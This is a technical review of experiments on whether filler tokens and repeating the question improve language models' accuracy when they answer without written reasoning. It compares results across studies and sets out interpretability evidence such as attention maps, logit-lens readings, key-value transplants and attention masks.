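| Lanham and colleagues | A 175B assistant | Eight multiple-choice tests | None | Zero or slightly negative |
| Jang and colleagues | 1.7B to 32B | Multiple-choice tests, maths | None | Up to +12; collapse at great lengths |
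| Greenblatt | 17, mostly commercial | Arithmetic, competition maths | 10 | −21 to +14 |
| Brauer and colleagues | DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and K2.5, Qwen 3 480B | Facts, letters, equations | 5 | 0 to +30 |
| Baherwani and colleagues | 13, commercial and open | Multiplication, arithmetic, code | 0 to 20 | About −3 to +11 with counting, except +30 for Opus 4.6, which selection may have inflated; down to −91 with lists of words |

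When two studies tested the same model on the same kind of problem, they got similar results. On nested arithmetic with counting to 100 as filler, Opus 4.5 gained 11.9 points in Greenblatt's test and 11.2 in the test by Baherwani and colleagues. Sonnet 4.5 gained 5.7 and 8.7 points, and Qwen3-235B lost about one point in both. Most of the conflicting results come from different tasks. The 13-model comparison is the clearest evidence of this, because each model received the same filler on both tasks.

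| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Change | Multiplication, no filler | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | +0.1 | 98.5% | +1.5 |
| Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | +30.0 | 65.7% | +7.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | +10.7 | 96.0% | +1.0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | +11.2 | 71.8% | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | −1.8 | 70.6% | +7.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | +8.7 | 61.0% | +4.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | −0.6 | 92.0% | +3.1 |
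| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | +3.0 | 33.2% | −2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | −2.9 | 99.3% | −0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | +0.6 | 77.0% | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | +0.2 | 31.5% | +4.3 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | +1.5 | 42.2% | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | −1.3 | 69.6% | −0.4 |

Asterisks mark the models for which the experimenters could not write the start of the reply, so selection may distort those models' results. For the other models, many of the two- or three-point changes could be due to chance.

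**Baseline ability** explains much of the pattern on arithmetic. Filler can only help with problems that a model nearly solves without it, and a model that scores 12% probably has few of those. In Greenblatt's test, the five models that gained on arithmetic all scored at least 28% without filler, and no model at 25% or below gained significantly. The table shows a similar divide, except that DeepSeek V3.2 gained nothing despite a higher baseline than Sonnet 4.5's. Models that already score 99% have almost no room to improve.

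On multiplication, a model's baseline accuracy didn't reliably predict whether filler would help. With filler, GLM-4.7 gained four points from a baseline of 31.5%, while the newer GLM-5 lost three from 42.2%. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B started within a point of each other, but only DeepSeek gained. On the equations, Kimi K2 doubled its score from a baseline of 18%, so there is no general baseline threshold below which filler is useless.

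Jang and colleagues found that the weakest model gained the most. On ARC, a set of school science questions, adding 64 spaces raised the accuracy of SmolLM2 1.7B from 42.7% to 53.0%. Qwen2.5 32B never gained more than 0.2 points from spaces, but it started at 95.2%. Jang and colleagues suggest that extra positions make up for a small model's limited capacity.

There are reasons to doubt this. Gemma 3 4B, the second smallest model, lost two to three points on MMLU at every length. The prompts contained no worked examples, and the answer was whichever option letter had the highest probability, so a weak model could improve simply by losing a bias towards one letter. Putting spaces before the question would have helped to test this, but Jang and colleagues compared only positions before and after the "Answer:" label. Llama 3.1 8B gained at most 2.5 points on MMLU, which is close to the 2.4-point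 difference made by changing how a single space was tokenised for this model in the experiment described earlier.

Their results during training better fit the idea that a model needs some ability before filler helps it. They tested saved versions of OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on ARC with 64 line breaks as filler. The line breaks lowered accuracy for most of pretraining and gave a slight gain only near the end. After instruction tuning began, the gain was about one point at every stage.

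**Task structure** matters too, and a task with sequential steps can gain more than a parallel one. DeepSeek V3 gained only three points on the two-fact questions, where it can look up both numbers at once, but thirty on the equations, where each of the four steps needs the one before. Opus 4.5 gained twelve points on arithmetic expressions like the one shown above, in which five of the six operations form such a chain. The proofs might suggest the opposite pattern, with the most parallel tasks gaining most, because dots add parallel work but no serial depth.

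This doesn't contradict the proofs. A chain of four or five steps may fit easily into a model with 61 layers. If so, these models need something other than more depth. A commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested that filler works a little like making several attempts at once. That could help with a serial problem if each attempt fits into the available layers, but accuracy figures alone can't show whether the models do this.

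It is still unclear why DeepSeek V3 gained thirty points on equations and almost nothing on nested arithmetic. The difficulty of the individual steps may explain it. The steps in the equations are easy, such as doubling 79 or subtracting 21, while the nested expressions involve products like −35 × 23, followed by division with rounding. If the model often gets one of those harder steps wrong, having more room to carry out the others won't correct the answer. This is only a guess, and the newer DeepSeek V3.2's gain on four-digit multiplication is some evidence against it.

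The prompt probably accounts for some of the remaining differences. Greenblatt put the filler in the user's message, while Baherwani and colleagues put it at the start of the model's reply. The DeepSeek results also compare prompts with different numbers of worked examples and different amounts of filler. Nobody has changed only the task while testing DeepSeek V3, so its thirty-point gain is better evidence that filler can help than of why it helps so little elsewhere.

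### How the gains compare with written reasoning

On the competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% when it answered directly, 51.0% after counting to 300 and 90.6% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Counting raised the score by about an eighth as much as written reasoning did. Baherwani and colleagues likewise describe their gains from filler as small compared with those from written reasoning on the same problems.

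The comparison isn't length-matched, but length is unlikely to explain the gap. If it did, accuracy should have kept climbing as Greenblatt added more numbers, but Opus 4.5 never got above 51.5% and scored 50.2% after counting to 3,000. Most of the benefit of written reasoning on these problems must come from something a fixed sequence can't supply, whether that is the information in the steps or the longer serial chain the model builds by writing them.

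## Tests that repeat the question

An experimenter can lengthen a prompt by giving the question twice instead of adding filler. The second copy adds no information, but it differs from filler because its tokens change with the question and give the model something different to work with at each position.

### What a second reading changes

When the model first reads the question about tungsten and carbon, it processes "tungsten" without access to "carbon", which comes later. In a second copy of the question, the model can use the whole first copy when it processes each word, so "carbon" is available when it reaches "tungsten" again.

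When the question is repeated, the second "tungsten" is already present in the first layer. A dot after the question has the same access to the earlier text, but the model must first use attention to copy "tungsten" to the dot's position, and it needs some way to assign words to dots.

This should matter most when the first reading leaves the model without information it needs. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) uses a multiple-choice question about which combination is a mixture rather than a compound, with options including "oxygen and nitrogen in air" and "sodium and chlorine in salt". If the options come first, the model processes them before it reads the question. It can still compare them afterward, but only using vectors it computed without the question. In a second copy, it can compute at each option whether that option is a mixture.

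Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, measured a similar effect on four-option reading-comprehension questions, using 21 models of up to 9 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came after the question and options. The lower figure is about what the models scored with no passage. Repeating only the options after the passage raised accuracy from 54.5% to 62.8%.

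That gain could have come from the extra positions alone. Two of Ok and Lee's other experiments are more informative because they left the length unchanged. When they kept the passage first but blocked the options from attending to it, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. When they put the passage last but replaced the options' vectors with those from the passage-first prompt, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 60.5%. The fall probably exaggerates the effect. It took accuracy well below the 54.5% scored with the passage last, which suggests that the blocking also disturbed the models in other ways. Still, both results show that accuracy depends on the information the model can use at a position as well as on the number of positions.

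### Repeating the whole prompt

Leviathan and colleagues repeated entire prompts, including the instructions, for seven models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, Claude 3 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek V3. They used seven sets of questions and ran the three multiple-choice sets twice, once with the options before the question and once with them after, which made 70 tests in all. When they asked the models not to reason, repeating the prompt gave significantly better results in 47 tests and significantly worse results in none, using a threshold of p < 0.1 on McNemar's test. Chance alone would produce about seven significant differences, and roughly half of them would be for the worse, so the result is very unlikely to be luck.

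The gains on multiple-choice questions were larger when the options came before the question, as one would expect if the second reading supplies missing context. The largest reported gain was on a task in which the model reads a list of 50 names and then has to give the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task rose from 21.33% to 97.33%. On the first reading, the model processes the whole list before it reaches the instruction specifying which name to give.

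Leviathan and colleagues built this task, and another that asks for the name between two others in a list, to show that repetition is useful, so we can't infer much about ordinary questions from the size of the gain. But the two tasks account for only 14 of the 70 tests, so at least 33 of the wins came from standard benchmarks.

To check whether length alone could explain the gains, they replaced the second copy with full stops of the same length. This did not improve performance. It is the most direct evidence in these experiments that the text of the second copy matters, but it has some weaknesses:

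- The prompt told the models to ignore the full stops because they were irrelevant. A similar label made no difference to Opus 4.5 in an earlier test, but it might affect other models.
- Many models encode a run of full stops as just a few tokens. If the lengths matched in characters rather than tokens, the full stops added far fewer positions than the second copy.
- The tests date from February and March 2025, and none of the seven models is among the five that later gained clearly from filler on arithmetic.

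The result doesn't show that filler is useless, even to these seven models. Brauer and colleagues found that it nearly doubled the score of one of them, DeepSeek V3, on systems of equations.

When the models reasoned step by step, repetition made little difference, with five wins, one loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues suggest this is because written reasoning often starts by restating the question anyway. *Echoes as Anchors* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found restatements in 71 to 86% of the solutions that three reasoning models wrote for GSM8K problems. Inserting a restatement into failed solutions raised accuracy by 7.9 to 10.4 points for two reasoning models, but did not help a base model without reasoning training.

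### Smaller and null results

Earlier work had found smaller gains. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, followed the question with "Read the question again:" and a second copy. Across seven sets of arithmetic problems, this raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy by an average of 3.8 points when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning and 2.2 points when it did. The version of GPT-3.5 then used in ChatGPT improved in 71% of the experiments, but it lost 4.3 points on the algebra set AQuA when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning.

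Xu and colleagues attribute the gain from repeating the question to both access to later words and extra computation, but they had no filler control to separate the two. Some of the gain may also come from the prompt's wording. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 77.8% with one copy of the question, 78.1% with two, and 79.5% when the phrase "Read the question again:" introduced the second copy. Most of the small gain came with the phrase, although that difference is only about 18 of 1,319 problems and could be chance.

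Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, only partly replicated the result. On 750 questions they had checked by hand, re-reading significantly helped two Llama 3 models, but GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus gained at most two points. The models could write out their reasoning, which may have reduced the benefit of repeating the question.

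Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, found no significant gain from repeating the question. They gave five models the question one, three or five times, but included the passage that contained the answer only once. In their main layout the passage came first, so the models could already use it when processing the first copy of the question, but they always processed the passage before seeing the question. Repeating the passage might have helped more.

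That can't be the whole explanation, because the experiment also included a layout with the question both before and after the passage. The model has then already read the question when it processes the passage, yet DeepSeek V3 scored 63%, 97% and 72% on the three question sets, compared with 63%, 98% and 73% in the main layout. Perhaps finding a fact in a passage doesn't require knowing the question in advance, and one of the sets was too easy to show much improvement. The largest gain, from 24% to 30% for Llama 3.1 8B, came when there was no passage and only the question was repeated. With 500 questions per set, the experiment could easily have missed gains of two or three points.

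### Repeats and filler in the same models

Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* allows a closer comparison because it tested repeats and filler on the same arithmetic and competition problems and required immediate answers. The prompts labelled each extra copy of the problem, as in "Problem (repeat 2)". The table shows accuracy in percent by the total number of copies.

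| Model and task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, arithmetic | 46.2 | 55.1 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 60.4 | 59.9 |
| Opus 4, arithmetic | 42.9 | 49.9 | 52.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 | 54.2 |
| Sonnet 4.5, arithmetic | 34.7 | 41.1 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 42.8 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4.1, arithmetic | 15.3 | 16.5 | 16.4 | 15.2 | 15.1 | 14.2 |
| Opus 4.5, competition | 45.2 | 49.2 | 51.3 | 51.2 | 51.5 | – |
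| Opus 4, competition | 37.0 | 41.8 | 42.2 | 42.3 | 42.3 | – |
| Sonnet 4.5, competition | 35.1 | 38.1 | 39.1 | 39.4 | 39.9 | – |
| GPT-4.1, competition | 20.2 | 21.7 | 22.5 | 22.4 | 21.7 | – |

One extra copy of the question raised Opus 4.5's arithmetic accuracy by about nine points, and going from two copies to ten added another five. This further gain is harder to explain by access to later words, because the second copy already provides that access. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026), which used repetition to label the words in a text, hypothesizes that further copies give the model more processing capacity for each token. Repeats may therefore help partly for the same reason as filler.

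The next table shows the change, in percentage points, from repeating the question or adding filler in the form of counting. The arithmetic tests used ten copies of the question in total or a count to 100, and the competition problems used five copies in total or a count to 300.

| Model | Arithmetic, repeats | Arithmetic, filler | Competition, repeats | Competition, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
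| Opus 4.5 | +13.0 | +11.9 | +6.0 | +5.8 |
| Opus 4 | +10.7 | +8.2 | +5.3 | +7.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | +5.9 | +5.7 | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +17.1 | +13.6 | +7.5 | +6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +15.1 | −21.4 | +6.6 | +7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | +8.3 | +1.2 | +4.0 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.7 | −1.2 | +4.2 | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.5 | +1.3 | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.8 |

Repeating the question and adding filler help Opus 4.5 about equally. The simplest reading is that the model can already use filler positions to work on the problem, so filling them with the problem's words adds little. The two gains could also have different causes and happen to be similar in size. Testing repeats and filler together would help distinguish these explanations, since gains with separate causes should partly add up.

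Repeating the question raised GPT-5.2's arithmetic score by 8.3 points, while counting gave no significant gain. Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score rose from 53.2% to 68.3% with repeats but fell steeply with counting. The gain shows that extra text before the answer doesn't generally harm its arithmetic, so something about the counting must have caused the fall. On the competition problems, both methods helped Gemini 3 Pro about equally.

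Nine extra copies of an arithmetic problem probably take more tokens than counting to 100. The extra length is unlikely to explain much of the difference for Opus 4.5, because its accuracy did not improve when it counted further. There are no results at other lengths for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Greenblatt thinks models become able to use repeats fairly suddenly as they get more capable, while their use of filler improves more gradually and eventually catches up. Qwen3-235B's results on the competition problems fit this, since it gained clearly from repeats but not significantly from filler. The results of older Claude models also fit. Sonnet 3.5, for example, rose from 20.9% to 26.1% with five copies, although there are no filler results for it.

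The gap between repeats and filler is a problem for the simplest forms of both main explanations. If only the number of positions mattered, full stops of the same length should help as much as a second copy of the question. The second copy shouldn't help at all if text helped only by supplying new information. The wording can matter even when it adds no information, because it affects what the model can compute at the extra positions. A model that gains only from repeats may be unable to use filler positions for computation, and its failure isn't evidence about models such as Opus 4.5 that can.

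A prompt effect is still possible, because repeating the question might signal that it is difficult or important. Adding a different question of the same length would be a stricter control than adding full stops, because it would supply ordinary words but not the words needed to answer the original question.

### Repeating only some of the words

*PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested repeating only part of the prompt. The method adds a second copy of the tokens that would be hardest for the model to predict from the preceding text, placing them after the prompt. With Qwen2.5-3B, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 66.9% without repetition, 68.5% with a full second copy and 68.3% with only about 15% of the tokens repeated. A full copy lowered the MMLU score from 62.5% to 60.3%, while the partial copy raised it to 63.2%.

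On the harder ARC science questions, repeating the least predictable tokens in the question helped much more than repeating randomly chosen ones or the most predictable ones. Each selection added about the same number of positions, so the difference must come from which tokens were repeated.

It is less clear how those words helped. Widjaja and colleagues introduced them with "Pay attention to these key tokens:", so the list may have worked as a hint about which parts of the question mattered. On most benchmarks, the models could also write up to 1,000 tokens before finishing their answer, so the repeated words may have improved the written reasoning instead of helping the model work on the question without writing out steps.

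## Measurements inside the model at the filler positions

In an open-weights model, researchers can record and change the vector at every position and layer. This lets them check more directly whether the model works on the question at the filler positions, which accuracy scores can't show. *PatchLens* (2026) divides such methods into two groups. Observational methods only read the vectors, to find what information the model represents. Interventional methods change a vector and measure the effect on the output, to find what information the model uses. This distinction matters for filler because a vector can contain a number that the model doesn't use later.

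### Attention from question to filler to answer

For each position, attention assigns a weight to every position it can read from, and the weights add up to 100%. Averaging these weights over many questions shows where each position gets its information.

Brauer and colleagues mapped attention in DeepSeek V3 on 100 questions like "What is the atomic number of silicon plus 62?" With or without filler, 70 to 90% of the attention from the answer position went to the instructions and worked examples. Filler changed how the remaining attention was divided. The table shows the shares at layer 40.

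| Prompt | Attention to the question | Attention to the filler |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | 15.8% | – |
| 10 dots | 3–4% | 13% |
| 100 dots | 3–4% | 18% |

In the middle layers, the dots gave 5 to 12% of their attention to the question. Later dots gave about 20% of theirs to earlier dots. Much of the information therefore seems to travel from the question through the dots to the answer.

Most of the 18% of attention that went to the 100 dots came from the question. Some fall in attention to the question is automatic, because the weights have to add up to 100%. But if the 18% had come evenly from everything else, the question's share would have fallen only to about 13%.

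The maps still don't show what information moved. Models often put spare attention on tokens that contribute very little, called attention sinks, and the dots could be sinks too.

### Reading numbers at the dots

A language model's final step turns a vector into a score for every token. The logit lens applies that step to vectors from earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there. At a dot, the last layer may predict another dot while an earlier layer gives a high score to "74".

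Brauer and colleagues applied the lens to questions such as tungsten's atomic number plus carbon's, with ten dots. At each dot and layer, they checked whether the highest-scoring number was exactly the one they were looking for. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, they found this pattern:

1. The first number (74) appeared most often at the first few dots.
2. The second number (6) appeared at later dots.
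3. The sum (80) appeared in the last layers, just before the answer position.

Kimi K2 showed the same general pattern, as did DeepSeek V3 with counting or 50 dots as filler. Most of this work used copies of the models compressed to 4 bits per weight, but an 8-bit copy of DeepSeek V3 gave nearly the same results.

When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, both numbers were still present, but the correct sum was among the two top-ranked numbers only 2.0% of the time, compared with 21.7% for correct answers. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them. The missing sum is weak evidence by itself, since 80 would be unlikely to appear in the last layers of a model about to answer 81. The presence of both numbers is more informative because it suggests that the error came after recall. On questions about the letters in a capital's name, the name was harder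 to find when the answer was wrong (48% compared with 58%), so some of those errors were probably failures of recall.

They also tested whether someone who didn't know the right values could find them. For each question, they added the scores over all the filler positions and the second half of the layers, and listed the top 50 tokens. They first subtracted each token's average score across questions, to remove tokens that always rank high. One list began with the Chinese word for boron and "Neptune", followed a little later by 93, 5 and "Np". The question was apparently about neptunium (element 93) and boron (element 5). The list also contained "Californ", and californium is element 98, the sum of the two numbers.

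Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, picked out both numbers from such lists for 82% of DeepSeek V3's correct answers. Its success rate fell to about zero when the experimenters gave it lists from the wrong questions. When they instead removed all the words from the lists, the rate was 36%, about the same as taking the two highest-ranked numbers. The 82% therefore depends on the element names as well as the numbers.

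The systems of equations contain no such names. In the earlier example, bec = 50, cad = 2·bec − 21, and the value to find is 2·cad − 29. The table shows how often each kind of value was among the five top-ranked numbers, for questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly.

| Value | In the example | Found in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Starting number | 50 | 22% |
| First product | 100 | 42% |
| Middle variable | 79 | 95% |
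| Second product | 158 | 86% |
| Answer | 129 | 65% |

The starting number was the hardest of the five to find, although it is the only one that appears in the prompt. So the dots hold more than a copy of the question, at least in the second half of the layers.

The logit lens can miss information that doesn't correspond to a word or number. It can also find information that the model doesn't use. In *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Bharadwaj (2024) applied the lens to a four-layer model trained on 3SUM, the puzzle about three items that add up to zero. Numbers from the worked solutions ranked highest in the first two layers. Dots ranked highest in the last two, with solution tokens often second. Bharadwaj concluded that the model reasons in the early layers and then overwrites the result with dots.

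Half of this model's training examples had a written solution where the others had dots. The model would therefore be likely to have the solution's tokens as its second choice even if it made no use of them. The lists also had only seven items, and Pfau and colleagues found that a model of this size could solve puzzles that short without dots.

### How the pattern differs from written reasoning

Brauer and colleagues used the lens to compare three ways of solving the equations, with 500 examples of each. When DeepSeek V3 answered directly, the whole chain appeared at the answer position, with early values in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it.

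So the filler pattern looks more like the model's usual single pass, spread over more positions, than like a hidden version of written steps. This is expected if dots allow more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence.

It also fits DeepSeek V3's large gain on the equations, whose short chain may need more room rather than more depth. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that filler lets a model explore several candidate answers at once, but they have no direct evidence of different candidates inside the model. Brauer and colleagues caution that their comparison is a visual summary of one task and doesn't establish that the two methods use different algorithms.

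### Transplanting stored results between questions

To find out whether the answer depends on what the dots hold, Brauer and colleagues moved the stored keys and values from one question to another. Suppose the donor question is tungsten's atomic number plus 62, which is 136, and the target question is silicon's plus 62, which is 76. The experiment then works as follows:

1. Run the model on both questions, with the same dots after each.
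2. At the target's dots, replace the keys and values in every layer with the donor's. Leave everything else unchanged, including the target question.
3. Let the model answer, and check how highly it ranks 136 among all possible next tokens.

The dots are the same in both prompts, so any relevant difference between their keys and values must come from the questions. If the dots were only a general cue, the swap would not favour 136.

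With 100 dots and 500 pairs of questions, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11. DeepSeek V3 gave the donor's answer in 13% of all cases, and in 22% of those where it had answered the donor question correctly and the target question wrongly. The model can still read the target question directly, which may be why most answers didn't switch completely.

In this first experiment, the dots might have passed on the word "tungsten" rather than the number 74, so the result doesn't show that they held a computed value. Brauer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on 409 pairs of equation problems with the same final calculation but a different middle value, such as 79. The donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15. The transplant changed 35% of the answers, but only 6.4% of all answers became the donor's, so it disrupted the calculation more often than it redirected it.

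They also tested whether the positions identified by the logit lens mattered. They paired two-fact questions that shared one of the two elements, and each question had 50 dots, which made 53 filler positions.

| Number that differed | Positions transplanted | Rise in the donor answer's rank | Full swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 places | 7.4% |
| First | The 12 where the lens found it | 65 places | 4.4% |
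| First | The other 41 | 12 places | 0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 places | 2.8% |
| Second | The 16 where the lens found it | 49 places | 1.1% |
| Second | The other 37 | 12 places | 0.2% |

The 12 positions where the lens found the first number had nearly the full effect, and the other 41 had little. The lens had therefore located information that the model used.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a value from the model's vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, and a powerful enough probe may do part of the calculation itself. Pfau and colleagues' retrained attention layer was a probe of this kind, so they needed an easier puzzle as a control. A transplant requires no training, and its result is a change in the model's own answer.

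Training with filler tokens can also change probe results at other positions. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on maths solutions with a pause token after each step. This roughly doubled how often a probe could recover the step's result from the full stop before the pause, to 28%. The model can't use later tokens when it processes the full stop, so the pause must have raised the rate by changing the model's weights during training.

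Transplants also have limits. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes that the results of such interventions depend on the pair of prompts, the size of the part replaced and the measure of success. For example, the same experiment produced a rise from rank 96 to 11 and a swap rate of 13%, but the rise in rank sounds more dramatic.

More importantly, the transplants don't show how much of DeepSeek V3's gain comes from the results stored at the dots. Some of those results may replace work the model would otherwise have done at the answer position. To measure their share, researchers would have to remove the question-specific content from the dots and check how much of the gain remains.

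### Filler that cannot read the question

Baherwani and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a different model, Qwen3-235B. The task was four-digit multiplication with no worked examples, and the filler was counting. They used an attention mask, which stops some positions from attending to certain others. The filler positions could attend to one another but to nothing before them, while the answer position could still attend to both the question and the filler.

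| Condition | Accuracy | Change in log-probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | 57.3% | – |
| Filler | 60.9% | +0.630 |
| Filler that cannot read anything before it | 60.7% | +0.641 |

The gain was almost the same when the mask blocked the filler positions from attending to the question. The vectors at those positions then contain no digits or partial products from the problem, so this gain has to be a prompt effect. A gain of 3.4 points is only about twice the standard error of a single score on 1,000 problems. The rise of about 0.63 in log-probability is more convincing, since it means the typical probability of the correct answer nearly doubled.

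In another series of runs, Baherwani and colleagues blocked one source of information at a time. Scores were lower overall in these runs, so each comparison needs its own baseline. Without worked examples, accuracy was 42.1% with no filler, 50.4% with counting as filler, and 49.5% when the counting had no access to the question. With ten examples and random numbers as filler, accuracy was 63.9% with no filler, 67.0% with filler, and 67.5% when the filler had no access to the question. Neither setting showed any sign that the filler's access to the question mattered.

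Blocking the filler positions from attending to one another lowered accuracy from 50.8% to 48.1% in the runs without examples. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler tokens build on each other. But accuracy with counting filler and without this blocking varied from 47.2% to 50.8% between runs, so the 2.7-point drop could easily be noise.

These results are compatible with the transplant results, which came from another model and other tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributed attention, or that the shift in token positions may matter.

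### Patching and probing on the code task

Baherwani and colleagues also studied the task of counting the variables in a short program. Here, a list of animals raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy a lot and Fibonacci numbers raised it only a little. They ran the model with Fibonacci filler but replaced the vectors at the filler positions with those from a run with animals, then measured how much of the difference in accuracy this recovered:

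recovery = (patched − Fibonacci) / (animals − Fibonacci)

A value of 1 means that the patch closed the whole gap.

| Layer patched | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20 or 30 | Between 0.93 and 1.14 |
| 40 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 60 | 0.40 |
| 70, 80 or 90 | Slightly below zero |

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in the early layers, though they note that early vectors may steer later computation without containing any useful result. The decline after layer 30 is more informative than the high values in the early layers, because replacing vectors in the lowest layers is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animals in the prompt. By layer 70, the patch no longer helped, so the later positions must already have received the information they use from the filler.

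Patching a single position had no meaningful effect, which suggests that the benefit is spread over the filler. The order of the filler also mattered. Fifty tokens of animals followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers kept most of the benefit of animals, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone.

They then averaged the vectors over the filler positions and trained a probe to predict the correct answer, with chance at 20%.

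| Layer | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filler | 48.7% | 53.3% | 41.3% | 56.7% | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Animals | 59.3% | 67.3% | 60.7% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 69.3% |
| Fibonacci numbers | 50.0% | 54.0% | 51.3% | 53.3% | 54.7% | 44.7% |

The probe did best with animals as filler at every layer shown, and animals also helped the model more. This fits the idea that the model works on the program at the filler positions. It could also happen if animals put the model into a better general state that improved the whole computation.

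The patching is inconclusive because it only moved vectors between two kinds of filler. Moving them between programs with different answers would be a better test.

### Meaningless tokens before the question

Shi and colleagues give the most detailed account of how meaningless tokens could have a general effect. They placed the tokens before the question, and the models wrote out their reasoning. Average scores rose by 0.2 to 5.2 points for all six models on both MATH-500 and AIME 2024, a set of competition problems.

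Their explanation starts with softmax, the formula that turns attention scores into weights. If a position gives the original token j a score of s_j, that token's weight is exp(s_j)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(s) over all the tokens it can read. Adding slashes makes the sum larger. If the slashes add T, every original weight shrinks by the same factor:

λ = Z / (Z + T)

If all the slashes also have the same value vector v, the output of attention becomes

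new output = λ · old output + (1 − λ) · v

For example, if the slashes take 10% of the attention, the new output is 90% of the old one plus 10% of v. Shi and colleagues argue that this change makes the inputs to the next part of the layer more varied, which leaves fewer of that part's internal values near zero. They suspect that digits and operators benefit most, because these tokens have more values near zero than ordinary words.

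The argument depends on several assumptions, and they don't all hold:

- **Identical value vectors.** This is right for the first layer, where every slash starts out as the same vector. It also fits two of their results. Repeating the word "he" 55 times helped as well, but a random sentence, whose tokens have different value vectors, did not.
- **Unchanged scores for the original tokens.** This is only approximate, because the slashes push the question further from the instructions and attention scores depend on distance.
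- **The same effect in later layers.** Shi and colleagues looked at the first three layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found a consistent fall in attention to the original tokens only in the first.
- **A shift that behaves like random noise.** Their proof treats the added term as noise with an average of zero. By their own account, however, the slashes push the output in roughly one direction. Adding a constant vector changes the average but not the variation.
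- **A large enough change in λ.** Rescaling is certain to increase the variation only if λ changes by an amount within a certain range. They derive the range but don't show that the slashes fall within it.

The formula therefore describes the first layer well, but the proof that it leads to more varied values is not convincing. Shi and colleagues did observe fewer values near zero in three models, so the redistribution seems real.

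To test whether this shift in values causes the gains, the researchers left out the extra tokens and moved the near-zero values in the first layer away from zero by random amounts.

| Model and test | Unchanged | Meaningless tokens | Direct change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 72.4% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 43.0% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
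| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 11.1% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

The gains are similar but small. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the scores look like averages over three attempts at each, so the gains there amount to one or two more correct answers out of 90. Without extra tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's score on MATH-500 ranges from 35.4% to 43.0% across Shi and colleagues' experiments, a much larger difference than any of the gains.

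Two changes can also raise scores by similar amounts for different reasons. The direct change made the written solutions more diverse, which may have helped by itself. Shifting other values in the same layer by the same amounts would be a useful control.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) conjectures that blanks at the start of a text might act as attention sinks, which would slow the mixing of information between tokens and keep them more distinct. Like the softmax argument, this doesn't require the blanks to contain anything about the question.

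The softmax argument may fit the masked filler in Qwen3-235B better than it fits the slashes. The mask keeps the question out of the filler's value vectors in every layer, so the filler can only dilute the answer position's attention and add a mixture of vectors unrelated to the problem. Nobody has shown that this effect raised the multiplication score.

### Which effect occurs where

Both question-specific computation and general prompt effects occur, but the evidence for each comes from different models and tasks.

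| Model | Task | Main evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Adding facts; equations | Transplants between questions | The model uses question-specific results from the filler |
| Kimi K2 | Adding facts; letters in names | Logit lens | Question-specific results are present; their use is untested |
| Small Llama model (34M) | 3SUM | Retrained last layer, with a control | Question-specific computation, after special training |
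| Qwen3-235B | Four-digit multiplication | Attention masks | A prompt effect |
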